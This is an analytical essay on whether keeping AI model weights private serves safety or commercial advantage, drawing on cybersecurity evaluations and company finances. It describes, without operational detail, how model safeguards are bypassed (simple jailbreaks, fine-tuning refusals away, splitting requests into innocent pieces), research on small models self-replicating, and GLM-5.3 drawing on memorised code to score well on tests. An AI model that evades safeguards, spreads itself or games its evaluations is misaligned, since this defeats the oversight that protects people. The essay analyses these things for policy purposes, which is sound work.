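# Hosted-only AI access: safety practice or commercial moat?

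## What hosted-only access is, and the two explanations for it

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training. Anyone who has the file can use a computer to run the model, which turns text into a reply, and can alter the model by training it further, all without asking permission. A model is open-weight if the company that trained it lets anyone download the weights. Under hosted-only access, the company keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through servers that the company or a partner runs. There are intermediate options, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions companies giving some users limited access to the weights, but most of the argument concerns open-weight and hosted-only models.

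Companies disagree about whether to release the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI among those that favour keeping these models closed, and the chip maker NVIDIA and the model-sharing site Hugging Face among those that favour open weights. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A developer that offers only hosted access is therefore holding back a lead of some months at any given time.

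Developers that offer their models only as a hosted service say this keeps dangerous abilities under control. Critics say it gives the developer a moat, meaning a lasting advantage that stops rivals from competing away its profits, and keeps customers dependent on one supplier. Both explanations could be true of the same company at once, which is much of why hosted-only access is difficult to judge.

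Suppose a bookkeeper wants a clause in a lease explained. With a hosted model, she types the question into a web page, or her accounting software sends it through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Software on a server in a data centre checks her account, may screen the question, runs it through the model's weights and sends back an answer. The same server lets the developer record her request, refuse it or charge her for it. The developer can also raise the price or replace the model next month. With an open-weight model, she downloads the weights and runs them on her own machine, if it is powerful enough. The lease never leaves her office and nobody can cut her off, but nobody would know if she asked for something harmful.

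### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is the standard statement of the safety case for hosting. It defines structured access as building "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", partly through software and often through administrative procedures. Structured access aims to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while preserving access to those that people can use safely.

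This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its model giving medical diagnoses could turn away customers who plan to use it that way, which is easier than removing medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building their own version of it. These controls include withholding the weights, defending against theft, and limiting how many questions a customer can ask, since a rival could train a copy on the answers.

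Shevlane argues that a model is both information and a tool, and that developers cannot publish only the harmless parts because the information does not divide neatly into safe and unsafe portions. Users know either too little to run the model or enough to do whatever they like with it. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers at Microsoft worried about offensive outputs and published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot as published, but those who found substitute code online could use it without restriction. A developer also cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on. Hosted access avoids these problems by lending out the tool, which lets the developer allow some uses and block others.

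Hosted-only access and structured access are different things. A company that keeps its weights private but answers any request from any paying customer has hosted-only access with almost no controls on use. Shevlane also describes ways of building controls into models that run on a user's own hardware, though he calls this an uphill struggle. To tell whether a developer is practising structured access, one therefore has to look at its controls, because hosting the model on its own servers is only weak evidence. Structured access, as Shevlane describes it, also doesn't require general secrecy, since outside researchers could study a model's inner workings without receiving a copy.

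### OpenAI's stated reasons, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI is a useful company to follow here because it has explained its release decisions in writing since 2019, and because the explanations changed.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and declined to publish them. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version and called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit who did so first and give the field time for discussion. It then began a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and pausing between them to look for harm. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the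 process, covers four sizes over nine months. In November OpenAI published the full model, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Revenue explains little of the GPT-2 episode. OpenAI had no product to sell until the following year, and it eventually gave the model away. A desire for publicity is harder to rule out. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that researchers at the time were split over whether the decision was a wise precaution or a stunt. GPT-2 is also a poor precedent for hosting. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure because model size is a crude way to control use and OpenAI had no control over what people did with the versions it published.

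Hosted-only access began with GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI offered the model through an API, its first commercial product, and kept the weights. In the post announcing the service, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could have used the weights. And an API made it easier to respond to misuse, since OpenAI could adjust access later if an application turned out to be harmful.

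So OpenAI named both revenue and misuse as reasons, and it named revenue first. The remark about size explains why an API is useful to small firms, but not why OpenAI would keep the weights from everybody else. OpenAI took some steps to address misuse. It admitted only approved customers, reviewed each application before it went live, and said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam. Shevlane, who treats GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, says the motivation was partly commercial and partly worry about harmful use.

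By March 2023, OpenAI was keeping secret nearly everything about how it built its models, as well as their weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI said it would show further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those two considerations against the scientific value of openness. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and that OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe ...’*). He said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable.

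This is about as direct as evidence of motive gets, since a senior insider ranked the commercial reason above the safety one. But it comes from one person at one company, and Sutskever was talking about the recipe for GPT-4. A company could have different reasons for withholding a recipe and for withholding the finished weights.

In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was gathering views on open weights, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards. It added that this had "limited consequences" for the time being, because even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". It also cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, which found no significant marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools already posed. OpenAI still kept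 GPT-4's weights private, so by then preventing a catastrophe can hardly have been its main reason for doing so. It had other safety reasons, however. It described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who had been using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running their own copies.

Over five years, OpenAI's stated reasons for restricting access to its models went from safety alone, to revenue and safety, to competition and safety, and its chief scientist said that competition came first. Each new model was both more capable of harm and worth more money than the last, so a company moved by either concern would have become more closed over the same period. The change in stated reasons therefore doesn't establish that safety was a pretext.

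### The moat argument

The commercial explanation has a forceful advocate in Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose own business depends on open models. In April 2026, after news that unauthorised users had reached Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from general release, Delangue (2026) wrote that APIs and limited releases "are not a safety policy, they're a business model". He made the case at more length in an interview with Turing Post the same year. Put in steps, with the commercial logic filled in, it goes roughly like this:

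1. Publishing a model's weights would let rivals sell access to it and let customers run it without paying the developer.
2. A developer that wants revenue therefore has reason enough to keep its best weights private, whether or not the model is dangerous.
3. Hosting gives much less protection than developers suggest.
4. So business interest is usually the real reason for hosting, and safety is a cover for it.

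The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Sutskever came close to asserting them about GPT-4's recipe. They establish that the profit motive would be enough on its own, but not that it was the only motive, because people often have two reasons for a decision, each sufficient by itself.

The third step has to close that gap, but only partly does. If hosting protects nobody, a developer that cared about safety should have noticed, but it might also be sincerely wrong. Delangue himself thinks that some of the people restricting access sincerely believe in it. His evidence for the third step is also mixed. He points out that people now laugh at the idea that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, which is a fair point about GPT-2 but weak evidence about models made seven years later. His stronger argument is about cybersecurity, where he thinks that restricting a powerful model leaves most defenders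 without it while a few attackers may get hold of it anyway. That is a serious claim about the effects of hosting, and it would be just as serious if every developer had good intentions.

### Motive, effect and justification

The moat argument tends to merge three questions: why firms choose hosting (motive), how hosting affects the amount of harm in the world (effect), and whether hosting would be the right policy whatever the firm's reasons (justification). Someone could agree with Delangue on motive and disagree with him on the other two. On motive, he says business interest is usually the real reason. On effect, he says restricted releases give a false impression of control. On justification, he is milder than his slogan suggests. He thinks it is "totally fine" for a company not to open its models, and objects mainly when it is not honest about why.

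An example that Shevlane uses for another purpose helps to keep these apart. Some laboratories print DNA to order, and they have to screen the orders because a customer could be trying to assemble a biological weapon. Suppose the owner of one such laboratory keeps the printing machine in-house purely because selling DNA by the order earns more than selling machines. The screening still stops dangerous orders, whatever the owner's motive. If it caught every dangerous order for ten years, that would be excellent evidence that the arrangement is safe but poor evidence that the owner chose it for safety, because an owner who cared only about money and screened because the law required it could have the same record.

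A company can also have both motives. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Stratechery, June 2026), Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say about danger, and that their policies keep turning out to be good for business, which he calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He finds the sincerity more worrying than cynicism would be, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify a great deal to themselves.

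Showing that hosting reduces harm is not enough to justify hosted-only access. Restriction also has drawbacks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that deploying some models with closed weights might significantly hinder open science or concentrate large amounts of power. A policy that prevents some misuse could still be wrong if its drawbacks are too great or if a lighter restriction would have prevented the same misuse.

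Motive does matter in practice, because outsiders see little of what happens on a developer's servers and have to rely on the developer's account of the risks and its choice of whom to admit. Shevlane raises this worry and says it is greater where developers have a commercial interest in selling AI services. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on who gets which capabilities, and could require developers to let outside researchers in. He adds that publishing the weights would not give the public this power either, because each user could run the model freely but would have no say over how anyone else runs it. In 2022 outside rule-setting was a proposal, and OpenAI was writing and enforcing the rules for GPT-3 itself.

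## What keeping a model on the developer's servers does for safety

If a criminal asks a hosted model to write an attack on a hospital's computers, the developer can intervene before the model answers, while it answers, and for months afterwards. The developer loses nearly all of those chances if the criminal runs a downloaded copy instead.

### One request through a hosted service

Requests to a hosted model come from an account, so the developer can ask for a login, a payment card or proof of who the customer works for, and can keep the strongest abilities for customers it has checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using the models that are best at writing exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a working attack), according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A developer could also ask people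 to register before they download weights, but anyone who registered could pass the file on.

Next, a safeguard classifier may read the request. This is a separate model that screens what users ask and sometimes what the main model answers. It runs on the developer's server, so the criminal cannot switch it off. Someone who has downloaded the main model can run it without the classifier, even if the developer published both.

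If the classifier flags the request, the server can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic controversially does with some requests to Claude Fable 5. If the classifier misses it, the main model may still refuse, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so downloaded copies have it too, but people who download the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

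A careful criminal might ask for help with an attack in small pieces that each look innocent. The developer can log requests, look for patterns across weeks or accounts, and ban the people responsible. A banned user may open another account, but that takes time. With a downloaded model, any monitoring is up to the user, and a criminal will not report himself. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists logging, access controls and policy enforcement among the jobs that pass to an organisation running the model itself, and some organisations, such as a hospital, may do them well.

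The developer can also act after something has gone wrong. If users discover a trick that gets past the safeguards, it can fix the problem for everyone at once. If no fix works, it can withdraw the ability, or the whole model. Shevlane thinks this matters because a technology's effects are hard to forecast before release. A developer that has published weights can offer an improved version, but cannot make anyone delete the old one. Copies might even spread without much human help. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, reports that Anthropic's researchers got small models to replicate across cheap Android TV boxes, and that every model they tested was open.

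When the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters. Only the training is in the weights, so anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could run it without the screening and monitoring systems.

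### How well the safeguards work

The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it had an interest in this result. Because the techniques were simple, the test is weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could do to Claude in a month.

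But other testers have found similar weaknesses in open-weight models. The research group SaferAI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible weapons uses. Constantin reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusals only from V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The testers got round them by asking again a few times.

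All these tests left the built-in safeguards in place. An attacker who has the weights doesn't have to trick the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.2 may resist manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host it themselves can still circumvent its safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that users can change a model's behaviour "with minimal cost and effort" by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. They add that users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while training a model for something else. Versions of GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed were already circulating by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3 ...* (2026), a machine-written French summary of Anthropic's findings.

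So hosted safeguards can be much stronger than the ones that survive a download, but they are not always strong in practice. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while it was still hosted. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, found that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits or attacks. Hosting made better safeguards possible, but Moonshot had evidently not put them in place. Unauthorised users can also gain access to a hosted model, as happened with Mythos.

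Strict safeguards hinder defenders as well as attackers. A hospital's security team checking whether a flaw in its own system is dangerous may send almost the same request as a criminal. If the service refuses both, it stops an attack but also leaves the flaw unexamined. This is one reason for a service to check who its users are as well as what they request.

### Marginal risk and a simple formula

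A model can be dangerous and still add little danger to the world. If a criminal can already find the same attack in a textbook, or get it from an older model, a new model that offers it changes very little, and its marginal risk is low. To judge hosted-only access, one needs the harm that publishing the weights would add beyond what hosting the model would. One also needs to know how long that difference would last, because sooner or later somebody else may publish a model that is just as capable. As a formula:

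**harm averted by withholding = (monthly harm under open release − monthly harm under hosted release) × months until a comparable open-weight model appears**

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose hackers do 100 units of damage a month using existing tools. A new model would raise this to 102 if hosted and 110 if its weights were released. Withholding the weights therefore averts 8 units a month. The original 100 doesn't affect this figure because it occurs either way. Withholding averts 40 units in total if a comparable open-weight model appears after five months, but about 2 if one appears after a week.

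The first part of the formula can be negative. If publishing the weights helped defenders enough to cut damage to 95 units a month, withholding the weights would do harm.

The marginal risk of a hacking model depends on the ability in question. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. That lowers the marginal risk of a model that finds flaws. But an attacker also needs an exploit. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded from about fifteen benchmarks that Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, was a major advance at building exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the model's release.

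### How many months open-weight models trail

AISI has measured the delay for hacking by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated break-ins, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI that gave a wider range of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

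How far open-weight models lag behind varies, even within hacking. One of AISI's simulated break-ins has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed it in 1 of 10 runs, so open-weight models were only a few months behind on that test. But AISI and CAISI also asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it for 20 flaws on average.

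For these comparisons, AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' hosted safeguards to measure the most each model could do. A criminal using the public version of a US model would get less help. So the delay in what attackers can use is probably shorter than the delay in ability, and may be zero or negative if the hosted safeguards work well.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos

GLM-5.3 is the best case so far for testing the formula. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. On 14 August, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. The two releases were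 between four and five months apart.

Whether that is the right number of months depends on whether GLM-5.3 is really comparable to Mythos. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5, a later version, at detecting flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building (54.4% to 78.0%). In a six-hour trial, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Oddly, Z.ai rated its own model lower than a competitor did, partly because it chose a stronger version of Mythos for comparison. Anthropic also had reason to stress how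 dangerous an unrestricted rival was.

Independent tests broadly support the view that GLM-5.3 is very capable but somewhat behind the leading models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and put it about four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That fits the ExploitBench scores, where AISI and CAISI had given GLM-5.2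 just 24%.

Scores for finding software flaws can overstate how well a model would do on code it has not seen. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular also hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a memorised copy of the original code. It would have no such copy of a hospital's private software. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem affects comparisons between open and closed models less than it affects the scores themselves.

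The other half of the formula, the difference in monthly harm, is much harder to estimate because none of these tests measures harm in the world. The benefit can still be expressed in months of the extra harm that attackers would do if anyone could run Mythos without restrictions. If the delay was four and a half months and restricted hosting prevented nine-tenths of that harm, withholding Mythos averted about four months' worth. If restricted hosting prevented only half, because of leaks or skilled evasion, withholding Mythos averted a little over two months' worth. This is a real benefit if a month of unrestricted Mythos would be very damaging, but a small one if most attackers would have kept using stolen passwords instead.

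The formula probably undercounts the benefit in one respect, because it treats every month alike and leaves out any benefit that lasts after GLM-5.3 appears. Defenders with early access to Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Any flaws they repaired stay repaired, so attackers using GLM-5.3 have somewhat fewer to exploit.

It may also overcount, because a hosted rival with weak safeguards would end the period of protection as surely as an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos within a month, completing the 32-step break-in in 2 of 10 runs. After that, the remaining protection depended partly on OpenAI's safeguards, which Anthropic did not control.

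The same reasoning applies to Z.ai. Its two-week pause gave everyone else that much more time, and Z.ai used it to test the model with vetted security partners. Withholding the weights permanently would have averted harm until another company published an equally strong model. That might have taken some time, because Kimi K3, which had led the open-weight models in July, was well behind at building exploits, so Z.ai's decision to publish may have mattered a good deal. A developer that expects someone else to publish soon will conclude that its own restraint achieves little, and if several developers reason this way, they will make the expectation come true by publishing.

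### The argument that open weights make people safer

Supporters of open weights can accept this arithmetic and still argue that it leaves out the benefits to defenders. They say openness lets outsiders inspect a model, lets organisations defend themselves on their own machines, and frees them from depending on one supplier. AISI, which warns about the permanent risk of releasing dangerous weights, also recognises these benefits and uses open weights in some of its safety research.

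Local defence is the most important of these for the formula, because it could make the first part negative. A hospital that cannot easily send its logs and vulnerability reports to an outside company can search them on its own computers with an open-weight model. The security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

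Attackers get the same tool at the same price, and a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's restrictions. In the invented example above, open release did 8 more units of damage a month than hosted release. Open release would be better only if it let defenders prevent more than 8 units a month that they could not have prevented with hosted access. The 10,000 flaws found with Mythos suggest that defenders can do a lot with hosted access, at least in the organisations admitted.

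Releasing a powerful model's weights to everyone at the same time would also probably help attackers more than defenders in the first weeks. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. The balance could shift later as defenders work through the backlog of flaws. This is a better argument for giving defenders a head start than for never releasing the weights.

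The argument for local defence also depends on how well hosting keeps the best models away from criminals. If it works, a small hospital with an older open-weight model has as good a model as its attackers, who have to use the same one. But if criminals can get into the hosted model and the hospital is not an approved customer, the attackers have the better model, and an open release would help the hospital catch up. Delangue's complaint that restriction mostly keeps out defenders is therefore strongest if criminals can often get into hosted models. Anthropic's finding that simple attacks never got past Claude's safeguards is evidence against this, while the unauthorised access to Mythos is evidence for it.

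Inspection gives a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous model. Outside researchers need some access to frontier models, but they can get much of the benefit of having the weights from a model that is a few months behind. The formula leaves out the benefit of not depending on one supplier. AISI notes that a provider cannot change or retire a model that users run for themselves. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous hosted model can also withdraw the one that a hospital's security team has built its work around, and the customer still faces that risk long after comparable open-weight models have appeared.

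The safety benefit of hosting depends on the model. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, said in October 2026 that open models carry more risk "by definition". As Constantin points out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a narrower position in July, when he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. The formula supports Amodei's position. For a model with no dangerous abilities, the difference in monthly harm is about zero, so withholding the weights prevents almost no harm, however long the delay. The same is true of a dangerous model once an open-weight equivalent exists. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks in June 2026, so keeping the weights of Opus 4.6 private can have done little since then to prevent hacking of that kind. It might still prevent other harms, because AISI tested only hacking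 and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else.

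## How hosting earns and protects revenue

Keeping an older model's weights private may prevent little harm, but it can still make money. Customers who want that model have to buy access to it from its developer or a partner the developer has chosen. Once the weights are public, any company with enough computers can sell access to the same model.

### How rival hosts push down the price

Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a word. In an invented example, a developer spends $1 billion training a model, then sells 200 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million. Answering requests costs it $2 per million tokens, so it makes $8 on every million, or $1.6 billion a year, and earns back the cost of training in less than eight months.

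Now suppose the developer publishes the weights. Other companies download them and start selling access to the model. These rival hosts also pay about $2 per million tokens to run it, but they have no training bill to recover. A rival can charge $2.50 and still make a profit, and the developer has to match that price or lose its customers. Even if it matches the price and keeps every customer, the first year looks like this:

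| | Weights private | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2.50 |
| Revenue | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Margin before training costs | $1.6 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Result after paying for training | $0.6 billion profit | $0.9 billion loss |

Cheaper tokens would attract more buyers, which would help a little. But at a margin of 50 cents per million tokens, the developer would have to sell ten times as many to recover its training costs within the year, while competing with rivals for those sales.

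Prices follow this pattern. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Sixteen hosts offered the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. All five services that sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In the summer of 2025, the average price weighted by use was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight models.

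Nagle and Yue attribute this gap mainly to competition among hosts. They are probably right, but they could see only prices, not closed developers' running costs, and some of the open-weight models may be cheaper to run. Open-weight models with more hosts also tended to have lower prices, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.23).

A developer that publishes its weights might still be able to charge a little more than its rivals. Hosts run the same model in different ways, and some compress the weights to save money. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that a host's price is some guide to its speed but not to how well its copy will do a particular task, so some customers may pay extra for the developer's own version. Very large models also need a lot of hardware, so fewer companies can host them and their prices would probably fall more slowly. *The Reaction of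 Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because it could not serve everyone who wanted it.

A licence can also protect some of the revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In principle, a developer could publish its weights and still collect money from the customers best able to pay, if it can identify them and enforce the terms.

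Some companies publish weights because they earn their money elsewhere. NVIDIA gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that models run on. OpenAI and Google have published lightweight models but still charge for their best ones. The pricing example therefore fits NVIDIA much less well than it fits a company like Anthropic, which mainly sells access to its own models.

### Prices, data and retirement

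A developer that is the only seller of its model can charge different customers different amounts. Suppose a law firm would pay $10 for a task and a student would pay $1. The developer can sell the law firm its best model and the student a weaker one, or offer a large customer a private discount. If it published its best model's weights, a rival host would sell the law firm access to that model for little more than the cost of running it.

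*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a single company's most expensive model can be priced at 200 times as much as its cheapest, a spread about ten times wider than the difference in the company's costs. Some of that spread reflects the expensive model's higher quality, but only a company without direct competition for its best model can charge so far above cost for the improvement.

Hosting also shows the developer how people use its models. The developer can see which answers customers correct and which tasks they give up on, and can use this to improve the next model, as far as its agreements with customers allow. Taboga says Anthropic has extensive data of this kind from businesses, while OpenAI has it from the largest base of consumer subscribers. Rivals cannot buy these records. If customers run downloaded weights themselves, they keep the records, and if they use a rival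 host, that host can learn from the records instead of the developer. How long the advantage lasts depends partly on distillation, which developers forbid because it lets a competitor train a model on their model's answers.

A company can also lose customers by collecting their data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's finances, mentions "data retention issues" with Claude Fable among the company's difficulties in the third quarter of 2026.

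The developer of a hosted model decides when to retire it. The developer may have a good reason, such as freeing up scarce computers for a better model. But retirement also moves customers to a newer product at a price the developer chooses.

### Switching costs and lock-in

Suppose an insurance company has written 300 prompts for handling claims and tested each one on Claude. Another model might be just as capable but give wrong results on some of the prompts, so the insurer would have to retest them all. It may also have connected Claude to its customer database, given it permission to use certain tools, and signed a contract for the year. Any of these can make it cheaper to stay than to leave, even if a rival charges less. Taboga adds chat histories, since a new supplier will not have them.

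PitchBook, an investment research firm, thinks Anthropic's real moat is switching costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, whereas switching costs last. It cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which many businesses have built into the systems they use to test and release software. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of the market for business coding tools at 54%.

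Customers can also become dependent on open-weight models. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It could stop using most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. So switching costs can be high even when a model's weights are public, and they vary a lot even within one company.

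But private weights change who benefits from those costs. A company that depends on an open-weight model can keep it and move to a cheaper host, or run it on its own computers, while a customer of a hosted-only model also depends on the seller. DoorDash can decide when to begin its six months of work, but that customer may have to begin when the developer announces the model's retirement.

Customers can partly protect themselves from lock-in. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the advisory firm Forrester tells buyers to resist long contracts and consider using several models. But setting up and testing a second model costs money too.

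### Anthropic's finances

In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. The filing gave outsiders their first detailed look at the finances of a company that depends on hosted access.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, reaching $11.6 billion after $4.7 billion in the first, and the company made its first operating profit, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. An amended filing showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The $567 million operating loss came mainly from expensive computing capacity bought at short notice, and the expenses also included $2 billion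 in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, the operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

(The prospectus also reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, which sounds disastrous. Mowshowitz explains that this was an accounting effect of the company's own rising value, and that its cash flow for those six months was positive.)

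The 15% is not comparable to the $8 out of every $10 in the invented example, because it is calculated after subtracting research and other costs as well as the cost of serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or almost 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. That total covers both answering customers' requests and training new models, so it can't be used to work out how much Anthropic makes on an extra million tokens.

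The accounts show how much Anthropic needs the revenue. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Williams says annual revenue will have to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for commitments on this scale. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly. But it still has to pay its suppliers, and it would struggle to do so if it published its best model and rival hosts drove the price down towards cost.

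This is strong evidence that Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, but much weaker evidence that it has a lasting moat. Revenue can grow twelvefold in a year because the product is good and demand is growing fast, and rivals may still take the business later. Between the second and third quarters, contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may be part of the reason. The reduction was only about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, so competition had not yet hurt Anthropic nearly as much as rival hosts hurt the developer in the example.

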